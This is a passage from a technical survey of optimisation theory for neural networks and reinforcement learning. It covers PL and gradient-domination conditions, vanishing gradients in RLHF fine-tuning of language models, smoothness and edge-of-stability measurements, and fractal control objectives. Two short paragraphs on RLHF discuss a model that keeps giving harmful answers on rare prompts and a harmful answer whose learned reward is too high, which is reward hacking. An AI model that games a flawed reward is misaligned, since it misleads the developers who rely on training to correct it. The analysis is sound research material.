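which is lowest at k = 1. As k grows, the cost grows without limit but its slope only approaches ½, so no single μ works for all k. At a given k, the largest μ that the inequality allows is (k+1)²/(4k³). This is 1 at the optimum, 0.03 at k = 10 and 0.0026 at k = 100. From k = 100, gradient flow (the limit of very small steps) first lowers the cost at a steady rate of about ¼ per unit of time, and converges exponentially only near the optimum.

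In discrete time, the regulator satisfies a global PL inequality. But in Sontag's example the constant goes to zero as the time step shrinks, so the inequality gives only a very weak guarantee for a controller that acts very often. In continuous time a weaker inequality holds, in which the lower bound on the gradient levels off when the gap to the optimum is large. It still guarantees convergence if training starts from any policy that stabilises the system.

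A bounded gradient also makes training more vulnerable to errors. In the example, a persistent error of more than ½ in the estimated slope can push k upwards forever once k is large. Under a global PL inequality, the gradient grows with the gap, so it exceeds any fixed error once the gap is large enough.

Gradient domination can fail when the controller sees only noisy measurements of the state. The standard controller keeps a running estimate of the state. Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025) explain in *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* that, with this parameterisation, the cost has multiple stationary points and a small gradient doesn't imply a nearly optimal controller. They recover gradient domination by having the controller act on a record of past inputs and measurements. The result is exact only for an infinite record, but the error shrinks geometrically as the record gets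 longer. The result also requires a restricted class of controllers, a reachability condition and sufficiently small steps.

The task is the same in both parameterisations, so gradient domination depends on the parameterisation as well as the task. A proof for one architecture therefore doesn't carry over to another, even if both can represent the same policies.

### Softmax policies and a one-in-a-million action

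A tabular softmax policy has one parameter for each action in each state. With a single state, the derivative of the average reward J with respect to the parameter of action a is π(a) · (r(a) − J). For the best action a*, r(a*) − J is the whole gap to the optimum, so

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(a*) · (J* − J).

This is a form of gradient domination, but its constant is the current probability of the best action. It is also weaker than the PL inequality near the optimum, because it bounds the squared gradient norm below by a multiple of the squared gap rather than the gap itself. The gap then shrinks like 1/t instead of geometrically.

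Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradient steps on a tabular softmax policy converge to the best policy in the limit. Mei and colleagues (2020) extended the inequality to many states, with a constant that includes the smallest probability the policy gives the optimal action in any state. They also showed that no uniform constant exists unless something keeps the action probabilities from becoming too small, as *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) notes.

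Suppose there are two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and the policy chooses the better one with probability p. The gradient of the expected reward is (p(1−p), −p(1−p)), with norm √2 · p(1−p), and the gap to the best policy is 1 − p. If p is one in a million, the norm is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. Half its square is about 10⁻¹² and the gap is almost 1, so μ can be at most about 10⁻¹². Under gradient flow, p grows at the rate 2p²(1−p)², which gives the times in the table. The last two columns show two other training methods on the same problem.

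| Starting probability of the better action | Gradient norm | Upper limit on μ | Time to reach 50%, policy gradient | Natural policy gradient | Supervised training on the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.009 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 54 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | 10⁻⁶ | 506 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.0001% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 500,013 | 13.8 | 7.4 |

In the last row, p stays below 1% for all but 54 of the 500,013 time units. The reward curve is therefore nearly flat for almost the whole run, as it would be if training had finished. With μ = 10⁻¹², the PL proof guarantees only that the gap halves within about 350 billion time units, far longer than the whole run, because it doesn't account for the gradient growing as p rises.

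The natural policy gradient rescales each step to undo the softmax's effect on the gradient, and leaves the plateau in about 14 time units. This advantage assumes exact gradients. A learner that estimates gradients from samples must first sample the better action, which takes about 16,000 steps on average at 64 samples per step. Until then every sample has reward 0, so neither method has any signal to learn from.

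Starting probabilities this low are common in tasks with many steps. A task that needs 20 correct choices in a row, each at even odds, begins with a success rate of about one in a million. Li, Wei and colleagues proved in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) that in discounted problems, the number of training steps needed can grow at least exponentially with 1/(1−γ), even with exact gradients and a starting distribution that covers the states well. Training that is guaranteed to converge in the limit may therefore make no visible progress in any feasible time.

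### Attention layers and wide networks

Neural networks introduce additional stationary points. *When is Fine-Tuning Scalable?* (Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the squared loss of a single attention head is neither convex nor PL. An attention head compares its input with a list of keys and returns an average of the corresponding values, giving more weight to those whose keys are closer to the input.

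A bad stationary point is easy to construct for such a head. Suppose two inputs have target outputs 0 and 1, both keys are equal, and both values are ½. The head then outputs ½ for either input, with an average squared error of ¼. Changing the keys doesn't affect the outputs, because both values are the same. Changing the values shifts both outputs by the same amount, which to first order reduces the error on one input as much as it increases the error on the other. The gradient is therefore zero, although different keys and values would fit both targets perfectly.

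Under stronger conditions, training can still reach a global optimum. In *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove this, up to a limited accuracy, for a one-layer transformer that learns from example answers while also learning which examples to use. They assume that some parameter setting fits all examples perfectly, that the matrix of internal representations is nondegenerate, and that the vocabulary is at least as large as the total number of answer tokens in the data. With 50,000 vocabulary entries and 100-token answers, the last condition limits the data to 500 examples.

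Most other positive results concern very wide networks near their starting point. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) argues that a local version of the PL inequality holds across most of their parameter space. The argument uses the tangent kernel Θ, a matrix with one row and one column per training example. Each entry is the inner product of the output gradients of two examples, divided by the number of examples n. For the squared loss, with e the vector of errors on the training examples,

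‖∇f‖² = (1/n) · eᵀΘe ≥ λ · ‖e‖²/n,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Θ. Since ‖e‖²/n is twice the loss, the PL inequality holds with μ = λ wherever λ is positive.

The eigenvalue can be positive only if the network has at least as many parameters as there are outputs to fit. A model with a billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens has too few. Proofs usually need far more parameters than this minimum. According to *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization* (Islamov, Ajroldi et al., 2024), even the mildest known width requirements would call for billions of parameters on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. The identity above also holds only for the squared loss, so it doesn't cover the reward objective of RLHF.

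Theorists working on deep reinforcement learning often prove something weaker than convergence to the best policy. Chen (2026), in *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derives conditions under which plain gradient steps approach a stationary point. But the two-action policy that picks the better action one time in a million would pass any practical test of stationarity.

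### Vanishing gradients in the fine-tuning of language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, found the same plateau in language models. For a prompt x, let V(x) be the average reward of the model's answers and s the standard deviation of their rewards. With rewards between −1 and 1 and answers of n tokens, they prove

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · n · G · s^(2/3),

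where G is the largest sensitivity of the network's raw output scores to its parameters. If all the answers that the model is at all likely to give have nearly the same reward, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, whether the answers are all good or all bad.

The policy gradient formula makes this plausible. Subtracting V(x) from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the gradient is the average of (r − V) · ∇log π. With softmax outputs, the norm of ∇log π is below √2 · n · G, so the gradient's norm is at most √2 · n · G · s. For rewards in this range, this bound is tighter than the published one. In the two-action example, s is 0.001 when p is one in a million.

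Razin and colleagues prove a similar bound for PPO, the most widely used algorithm for RLHF at the time. Optimisers such as Adam do not solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch. Prompts with varied rewards dominate that gradient, and the contribution of the others remains negligible after rescaling.

The team measured how common such prompts are in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. They estimated the mean and spread of the reward from ten answers per prompt. Three of the seven datasets contained a considerable number of prompts with almost no spread and a poor average reward. NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and ToTTo (descriptions of tables) had many of them, while the film-review dataset IMDB did not. Reinforcement learning improved the rewards on these prompts much less than on others.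 On datasets with more of these prompts, it also did worse relative to supervised training. Progress was also extremely slow in controlled experiments that ruled out poor exploration as the cause.

Higher learning rates, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output did not fix the problem. What worked best was a first phase of supervised training on good answers, whose gradient doesn't vanish when the good answer is rare. In the two-action example, the gradient of log p has norm 1.4 at p = 0.000001, a million times that of the average reward. This larger gradient explains the short times in the table's last column. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

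These experiments used small models from 2019 and 2020, but the results of Clay and colleagues with larger models fit the same explanation. Partial rewards helped in their work because some failed attempts then scored better than others. Training can therefore be improved by restoring variation in the rewards, either by changing the reward or by first widening the base model's coverage.

Reinforcement learning corrects harmful behavior most slowly on the prompts where the model misbehaves most consistently. Suppose a model answers 99% of prompts perfectly and gives a harmful answer to the other 1% with probability 0.999999. Its average reward is 0.99 and its gradient is almost zero, so training appears to have converged. A developer can find the harmful prompts by recording the mean and spread of the reward for each prompt instead of for the whole batch.

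The same plateau can protect against reward hacking. If the one-in-a-million answer is harmful and its learned reward is too high, slow training means the answer takes longer to become common. A proof that training reaches the optimum is reassuring only if the learned reward is accurate enough for the optimum to be desirable.

### A PL inequality from the Fisher matrix

Some proofs about preference learning obtain gradient domination by assuming that the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, F = E[∇log π · (∇log π)ᵀ], is at least some σ > 0. This matrix measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the policy's probabilities.

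The argument is simplest for a single prompt without a penalty. Let A(y) = r(y) − J be the advantage of answer y, and fit it by least squares as w · ∇log π(y) plus a remainder. The policy gradient formula then gives ∇J = Fw, so ‖w‖ is at most ‖∇J‖/σ. The gap to the best policy is the average of A over that policy's answers. If ‖∇log π‖ never exceeds B, it follows that

J* − J ≤ (B/σ) · ‖∇J‖ + (average remainder under the best policy).

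A small gradient now implies a small gap in performance between the current policy and the best one, except for a bias term that reflects what the network's gradients cannot represent. The least-squares fit keeps this remainder small on the current policy's answers. Keeping it small on the best policy's answers also requires coverage, meaning the current policy must give those answers enough probability.

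Tiapkin and colleagues use an assumption of this kind to analyse Nash learning with a policy that plays against itself. With a KL penalty of weight β, they assume

‖∇J‖² + ε ≥ 2m · (shortfall against the best rival),

where ε is the bias term and m plays the role of μ. They show that it holds for suitable policies with a well-conditioned Fisher matrix. With exact gradients, the shortfall then shrinks geometrically to a level of order ε/m. If m is 10⁻⁶, even a bias of 10⁻⁴ leaves no useful guarantee. Because the opponent changes with every step, their first theorem also needs a sufficiently large β. A second algorithm, which ties each round of training to the result of the previous one, removes this requirement.

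In the two-action example, one eigenvalue of F is 2p(1−p), or 0.000002 at the start of training, so the assumption excludes the plateau instead of showing that training can cross it. The other eigenvalue is zero, because adding the same number to both parameters leaves the policy unchanged. Large networks have many such redundant directions, so they don't satisfy the condition unless it excludes those directions. The KL penalty doesn't remove the plateau either, because training starts at the reference policy, where the gradient of the penalty is zero.

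Some restriction on the parameters is unavoidable. Karimi and colleagues show that a smooth PL function must grow at least quadratically with the distance from its set of optima. But the penalised objective has a bounded range when rewards are bounded and there are finitely many answers, each possible under the reference policy, and softmax parameters can move arbitrarily far from the optima. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore require their inequality only on a restricted region, and the algorithm returns the policy to that region after each step.

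They also trained Gemma-3-4B with a practical version of the second algorithm. A larger model judged its answers better than those from online IPO, a standard alternative, 56% of the time. This win rate doesn't show whether the Fisher assumption holds, because an algorithm can work well even when the conditions of its proof fail.

### Measurements along training runs

The direct way to test the PL inequality is to compute ½‖∇f‖²/(f − f*) at many points of a training run. The smallest value is the largest μ for which the inequality holds at all of those points. *From Sublinear to Linear* (Aich, Aich and Wade, 2025) reports this ratio for a small network that distinguishes the handwritten digits 3 and 8. Between steps 20 and 200, the ratio never fell below about 6.87, and the gap f − f* halved roughly every 46 steps.

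Their theory, based on the tangent kernel, guarantees much less. They report a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.06, but they calculated it from a sample of 100 of the 11,982 training examples. For the full set it can be at most about 0.0005, because adding examples cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue before normalisation, and normalisation divides it by a larger number. With that constant and their step size, the theorem guarantees only that the gap halves every 1.3 million steps. The theory also assumes that the network stays near its starting point. When they doubled the width to 1,024, the network moved about ten times as far and the measured ratio got worse. Halving the step size reversed both changes.

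Islamov and colleagues got a very different result for language models. For a three-layer LSTM, an older type of network, on two standard text datasets, μ could be at most about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. With a step size of 1 and μ = 10⁻⁸, the proof guarantees only that the gap halves every 69 million steps, which is too slow to explain why such models train well. In another experiment, on a classification problem known to have saddle points, the gradient reached zero while the loss was still large, which rules out every positive μ. Islamov and colleagues propose a condition that allows saddle points and local minima and report that it fits several architectures, including transformers, but it gives weaker convergence guarantees than the PL inequality.

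Both teams used the end of the run in place of the unknown optimum, which can hide the failure the measurement is meant to detect. Suppose someone trains the two-action policy from one in a million for 1,000 time units and takes the final reward as the optimum. The reward rises by about ‖∇J‖² × 1,000, so the measured ratio at the start is ½/1,000, or 0.0005. The true value is 10⁻¹², so a run that never leaves the plateau appears to satisfy the PL inequality with a constant 500 million times too large.

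A study from the Mila institute in Montreal measured a related property. Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues, in *No Wrong Turns*, trained each network twice, once to find its final weights and once to compare each gradient with the direction to those weights. They looked at the restricted secant inequality,

⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ ν‖x − x*‖²,

where x* is the nearest optimum. If f is smooth and this holds everywhere, the PL inequality follows with μ = ν²/L. The study tested it only along training paths, with the final weights as x*.

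The cosine of the angle between the gradient and x − x* was almost always positive but small, both for image classifiers and for a transformer trained on text. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it mostly stayed between 0.0075 and 0.02. With a cosine of 0.01, even the best step size brings the weights only 0.005% closer to x* per step, so halving the distance takes about 14,000 steps.

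Part of this alignment is an artefact, because the final weights are the sum of the steps that led to them. Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that the steps of a random walk in many dimensions also have a positive cosine with the direction to its end point, about 1/√k with k steps to go. With 10,000 steps left, the cosine is about 0.01, which is within the range measured on CIFAR-10. Their main argument that the alignment is not only an artefact is that the random walk's cosine rises sharply towards the end, while the networks' stays roughly constant for most of training. They also constructed two simple functions on which the same procedure gives negative values. Islamov and colleagues found negative values early in the training of their LSTM, so the pattern is not universal.

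None of these measurements concerns RLHF, and published estimates of a PL constant for an RLHF objective are hard to find. The closest substitute is the spread of rewards in Razin and colleagues' experiments. It can reveal a plateau, but a large spread doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

It would be possible to measure μ directly. If rewards cannot exceed 1, then 1 − J is at least as large as the true gap, and using it in the ratio avoids mistaking a plateau for the optimum. Noise is the harder problem, because the squared norm of a gradient estimated from samples is on average the true squared norm plus the variance, which makes μ look too large. This error can grow during training. In *Aiming towards the minimizers* (2023), the ratio of the average squared gradient on single examples to the squared full gradient rose almost linearly over 1,000 passes through MNIST. Taking the inner product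 of two gradients estimated from independent samples removes the bias, but on a plateau like the one in the two-action example, distinguishing the result from zero would take an enormous number of samples.

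## Smoothness: whether small steps have predictable effects

The convergence proof for the PL inequality relied on each gradient step lowering the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). That bound comes from smoothness, and most other guarantees for gradient training begin the same way. A gradient describes the loss only at the current parameters, but a training step moves some distance away from them. Smoothness limits how much the gradient can change on the way:

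‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

If this holds for all parameter settings x and y, and the steps are short enough, no step makes the model worse by the measure it is trained on. A model that starts out acceptable by that measure therefore stays acceptable throughout training.

### The descent lemma

Suppose training moves in a straight line from x to y. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient has changed by at most Lt‖y − x‖. Adding up the effect of these changes along the line gives the descent lemma:

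f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

A gradient step of size η goes to y = x − η∇f(x), so

f(y) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(x)‖².

The bracket is positive when η is below 2/L, so any such step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The total decrease over a run cannot exceed the starting gap, f(x₀) − f*. With η = 1/L, at least one of the first T steps therefore has a squared gradient of at most 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/T. If the starting gap is 5 and L is a million, 100,000 steps guarantee only that at least one step has a squared gradient of at most 100.

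The limit of 2/L is exact for a quadratic. Let f(x) = λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, the limit on the curvature is 2/η = 20:

| Curvature | Factor per step | Distance from the minimum after 10 steps, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 2.6 |
| 30 | −2 | 1,024 |

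Above a curvature of 10, each step overshoots the minimum. Training still converges if the curvature is below 20, but diverges above that.

### Measured constants and overshooting steps

In a paper later titled *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning*, Tran and colleagues applied their smoothness ratio to four training tasks. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on the larger ImageNet, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on two large text collections, C4 and the Pile. They used two optimisers for each task, stochastic gradient descent with momentum and AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter and is a standard choice for language models.

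In many runs the constants were between 10³ and 10⁶. With L = 10⁶, the descent lemma guarantees that a plain gradient step lowers the loss only if the learning rate (the step size η) is below 0.000002. The constants also rose when the learning rate fell during a run.

The team then measured a quantity closer to what the proofs use, the update correlation:

⟨∇f(x_{t+1}), x_{t+1} − x_t⟩.

Tran and colleagues computed the gradient on a fresh batch of data because the step depends on the old batch, so reusing that batch would bias the result. A negative value means the loss is still falling in the direction of travel when the step ends. The value must be negative for plain gradient descent with a step size below 1/L, and they know of no standard analysis of this kind that predicts otherwise.

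The correlation was negative on average in simple convex problems, as expected, but positive on average in nearly every deep learning run. The exception was GPT-2 trained on the Pile, but the correlation there became positive when the team shuffled the data or switched to C4. This suggests that the order of the text contributed, although Tran and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

The loss can fall even when the correlation is positive. In the quadratic with curvature 15, the first step goes from 1 to −0.5 and the loss falls from 7.5 to 1.9. The gradient at the new point is −7.5 and the step was −1.5, so their product is +11.25. Tran and colleagues suggest that the networks behave similarly, bouncing between the walls of a narrow ravine while making progress along it. The descent lemma can in principle cover this behaviour, but proofs that derive all progress from negative correlations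 cannot explain it.

Proofs based on convexity did somewhat better. The convexity ratio was above 1 for AdamW on CIFAR-10, above 0.5 for SGD with momentum, and between 0.1 and 1 for BERT, so the proofs still apply to these tasks. For GPT-2 the ratio was negative with both optimisers, and the loss on ImageNet was similarly non-convex. Yet GPT-2's loss looked convex when the team compared only successive points of the run. The loss can therefore look convex from each step to the next even though its gradients do not point away from where training ends.

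### The edge of stability

The size of L depends partly on the optimiser. Researchers usually measure curvature by the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) restates the central finding that the sharpness settles near 2/η when gradient descent uses all the data at every step and a constant step size η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that the effect appears across architectures, datasets and loss functions. Its example is a three-layer image classifier trained with η = 0.5, which makes 2/η equal to 4. The default step size in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) is 0.01, which makes 2/η equal to 200.

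On a quadratic, training would diverge as soon as the sharpness passed the limit of 2/η. Networks can avoid this because their curvature varies from place to place. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes how, above this limit, the parameters start to oscillate along the sharpest direction, which pushes them towards flatter regions.

A loss with two parameters shows how. Let f(x,y) = yx²/2, so that y is the curvature in the x direction. The slope in the y direction is x²/2, so a larger oscillation in x makes y fall faster. Start at x = 1 and y = 21, with step size η = 0.1. After ten steps the oscillation has grown to 1.8, but the curvature has dropped to 19.9, just below the limit of 20, and the oscillation begins to shrink. The loss rises from 10.5 to about 33 over those ten steps. In real networks, training also pushes the sharpness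 up, so it hovers around the limit.

A developer therefore can't satisfy the descent lemma just by measuring L and then choosing a smaller step. If the sharpness settles at 200 with η = 0.01, halving the step size raises the limit to 400, and the sharpness may eventually climb to that level too. The loss usually falls in the long run, but it is no longer guaranteed to fall at every step.

The limit takes other forms in practical training. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) finds that with small random batches, the quantity that reaches 2/η is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. For Adam, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the limit

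(2/η − γ) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the strength of weight decay (a pull on the parameters towards zero) and β₁ sets the momentum. It applies to the sharpness after Adam's rescaling. At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the second factor is 19. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports that formulas of this type still deviate systematically for some optimisers, and replaces the worst-case curvature with the curvature along the steps the optimiser actually takes.

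### Curvature in large language models

Most sharpness measurements used networks of about 10 million parameters, because the calculation takes a lot of compute and needs second derivatives that fast attention code often lacks. Kalra and colleagues instead find the smallest step size η_c at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss, and call 2/η_c the critical sharpness. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

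They applied this to saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model trained on 4 trillion tokens. The critical sharpness fell rapidly at first, then rose throughout the rest of pre-training and a second training stage. The learning rate was declining during the rise, which fits the theory, since smaller steps allow a higher sharpness. So the model's curvature changes throughout training, and an early value of L may be too low later.

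Critical sharpness can be much lower than ordinary sharpness, because it depends on the direction of the step. Suppose a quadratic has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 1% of the squared gradient lies in the sharp direction. The curvature along the gradient is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, so a single step lowers the loss for any η up to about 1, whereas the descent lemma guarantees a decrease only for η up to 0.02. But a step of size 1 multiplies the sharp component by −99. The loss falls slightly on that step, from 0.495 to 0.490, so a one-step test would not detect the danger, but the next step raises the loss to about 4,800.

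Kalra and colleagues also measured how large a fine-tuning step can be before it raises a loss other than the one being minimized. When they fine-tuned OLMo-2 7B mostly on mathematics, the loss on its original training text was about ten times as sharp along the update as the losses on other tasks. School mathematics scores improved most with steps large enough to raise the loss on the original text, while scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, held up best with smaller steps. Training on a mix with about 60% original text worked well for both. The descent lemma covers only the loss being minimized, so a step that is safe for that loss can still damage another ability.

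### Curvature bounds that vary with the gradient or the loss

If no single L fits a whole run, a proof might let L vary. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training*, proposed (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, which allows the curvature to grow with the gradient:

‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖.

The function x⁴ is not L-smooth for any L, but it satisfies the new condition with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1 because its gradient grows faster than its curvature.

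A fixed step size works badly under this condition, because a step short enough for the steepest region is needlessly short everywhere else. Gradient clipping, a common practice in language modelling, shrinks the step when the gradient exceeds a threshold. This keeps each step within a region where the gradient can't grow too much, and a version of the descent lemma then holds with L replaced by 5L₀ + 4L₁‖∇f(x)‖. The number of steps that clipped gradient descent needs does not depend on M, the largest gradient at any point whose loss is no higher than the starting loss. With a fixed step size, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows almost in proportion to M.

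The evidence came from two small models. In an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard text dataset, the estimated curvature rose with the gradient norm. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the two were correlated only with clipping and a large step size, not with the usual settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clipping lets training cross rough regions that an unclipped run has to avoid. If so, the optimiser again affects which regions are measured.

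In a later paper, *A theoretical study of the (L₀, L₁)-smoothness condition in deep learning*, Cooper finds that feedforward networks with at least two layers do not satisfy the condition with either squared or cross-entropy loss. Experiments in a companion paper, *An empirical study of the (L₀, L₁)-smoothness condition*, support this finding.

Even a network with two weights, u and v, can violate the condition. Suppose it outputs uv for the input 1 and should output 1, so the loss is (1 − uv)². Every pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly and has zero gradient, so the condition requires the maximum curvature there to be at most L₀. That curvature is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 at u = v = 1 and about 20,000 at u = 100, v = 0.01. It grows without limit as the weights become more unequal, so no L₀ is large enough.

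*Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions* (2024) proves a similar failure for another relaxed condition, using a network with only four weights. These counterexamples show that the conditions don't hold across the whole parameter space, but a training run that keeps its layers balanced may never come near the points where they fail. A proof could still work if it also showed that training stays away from those points.

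Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi take roughly that approach in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025), bounding the curvature by H₀ + H₁(f(x) − f*), which uses the gap between the loss and its minimum instead of the gradient. The two-weight network violates this bound too, so their proofs require balanced layers or a penalty on large weights. With those restrictions, the proofs cover several simple architectures, including a transformer with one attention layer. The bound also explains why developers usually increase the learning rate at the start of training. It allows high curvature when the loss is high, so early steps should be short and can lengthen as the loss falls.

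The team tested the condition on language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and found a roughly linear relation between estimated curvature and loss early in training. In the 70-million-parameter model, about 20% of the total reduction in loss occurred during the early phase, when curvature was falling. After that, curvature rose again while the loss kept falling, so the linear relation holds for only part of training.

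The curvature estimate is also flawed because it compares gradients from two different batches, so differences between the batches count as curvature. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and gradients clipped to a norm of 1, a step is at most 0.0001 long. A difference of 0.1 between the batch gradients could then add 1,000 or more to the estimate. Tran and colleagues avoided this by using the same batch at both points.

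Two papers extend the theory further. *Convergence Analysis of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Descent under Relaxed Assumptions* (2026) adds a third constant and shows that certain two-layer networks satisfy the new condition. The slope of their activation function must stay above a fixed positive number, which excludes the ReLU and the sigmoid. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, cover feedforward networks of any width and depth with smooth activations. In their bound, L becomes a polynomial in the size of the parameters, with degree 2d − 2 for d layers. For 12 layers the degree is 22, so doubling the parameters can multiply the bound by about four million. The theorem applies to networks that developers might build, but the steps it permits may be far too small to use.

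### Proofs without smoothness

Some theorists drop the assumption altogether. In one method that Tran and colleagues tested, the optimiser proposes a step Δ and then multiplies it by a random number s, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Integration by parts gives an exact identity:

average of F(x + sΔ) − F(x) = average of ⟨∇F(x + sΔ), Δ⟩.

Unlike the descent lemma, this identity has no (L/2)‖y − x‖² error term, so the curvature no longer matters. When the team trained GPT-2 with random scaling, the running sum of the right-hand side fell and stayed close to the measured change in loss, as the identity predicts.

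The resulting guarantees concern a weaker kind of stationary point. A point x qualifies if one can choose random points within a distance δ of it that average to x and whose gradients average to almost zero. For the function |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 away from the kink, every point within δ of the kink qualifies, because slopes from the two sides cancel. This approach needs a randomized algorithm, because without any smoothness a deterministic one may need a number of steps proportional to the number of parameters. A plateau like that of the two-action policy still qualifies as stationary.

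### Fractal objectives in control tasks

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that has nothing to do with the network. A policy acts many times in a row, and each action changes the situations that follow. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference grows by a factor of about e^λ per step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, show that the objective may have no gradient when

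λ > −log γ,

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, differences need to grow by only a little more than 1% per step.

The reason is that the effects of a policy change grow over time while discounting reduces their weight. A change of size δ takes about log(1/δ)/λ steps to grow into a large difference in behaviour. By then, discounting has reduced the weight of future costs to about δ^α, where α = −log γ/λ. The change in total cost is therefore of order δ^α. If α is below 1, dividing by δ gives a slope that grows without limit as δ shrinks.

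For example, suppose the state s is a number between −1 and 1, the cost at each step is |s|, and the policy sets the next state to 2s + b, cut off at −1 and 1. The state starts at 0, and γ = 0.99.

| Parameter b | Steps until the state reaches 1 | Total discounted cost (at most 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 40 | 68 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 83 |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 91 |

Changing one parameter by a trillionth raises the cost from 0 to 68. In this example, such extreme sensitivity occurs only at b = 0, where the policy keeps the system balanced at an unstable point. In a chaotic system it can occur at almost every parameter setting, which makes the graph of the objective a fractal, rough at every scale.

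The theorem guarantees only that the objective is at least as regular as the exponent α implies, and examples like this one show that it may be no more regular than that. But a chaotic system with a constant cost has a smooth objective, so a large λ suggests that smoothness may fail without proving that it does.

Wang and colleagues tested small neural policies on three simulated tasks. They randomly perturbed the policy parameters by different amounts and plotted the variance of the resulting cost against perturbation size on logarithmic scales. A slope of about 2 indicates an ordinary objective, and a smaller slope indicates roughness. The slope was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link arm, they estimated α at 0.43 with γ = 0.9. The one-legged hopper's cost curve was nearly straight at γ = 0.8 but too jagged at γ = 0.99 to show a slope.

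These experiments added up only the first 1,000 steps, and Wang and colleagues note that a finite sum has a gradient whenever the dynamics do. But that gradient can be useless. If the example above stopped after 40 steps, its slope just above b = 0 would be about 750 billion, and that slope would hold only over a range of b roughly a trillionth wide.

Random actions can smooth the objective, because a tiny shift in a policy's actions matters less when they already vary. But training often makes a policy less random. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the PPO objective for policies that add normally distributed noise to their actions. Under certain conditions, the expected sharpness grows like 1/σ² as the noise's standard deviation σ shrinks. At that rate, reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the objective about 100 times as sharp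 and reduces the largest stable step to about a hundredth of its size.

### Whether text generation avoids the problem

When a language model writes, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic, because the token is added to the text. Determinism alone offers no protection, since the example with b is deterministic too. Text generation differs from that example in three ways: there are finitely many tokens, the model assigns each a probability instead of choosing one outright, and the response has a maximum length.

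The average reward for a prompt is then a finite sum over all possible responses, J = Σ π(y|x)r(y). A small change in the parameters alters only the probabilities in this sum, and alters them smoothly if the network is smooth. This holds even though one different token early in a response can change everything after it.

One can also bound L. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and responses have at most n tokens. Let G and K limit the first and second derivatives of the network's raw output scores with respect to its parameters. Differentiating J twice gives

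L ≤ n · (5G²/2 + √2·K).

The bound grows in proportion to n rather than exponentially, because the random contributions of successive tokens to the gradient of log π are uncorrelated and so their expected squares add. The same argument applies to an agent that calls tools or controls a chaotic machine by choosing among finitely many commands, as long as it makes at most n random choices and its parameters affect the outcome only through the probabilities of those choices.

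Text generation thus avoids the fractal problem, but not the other difficulties in this section. No fixed G and K hold for all parameter settings, because the layers of a network multiply one another as u and v do in the two-weight example. In a chaotic task, similar responses can also receive very different rewards, which makes the true gradient hard to estimate from samples even though it is well defined.

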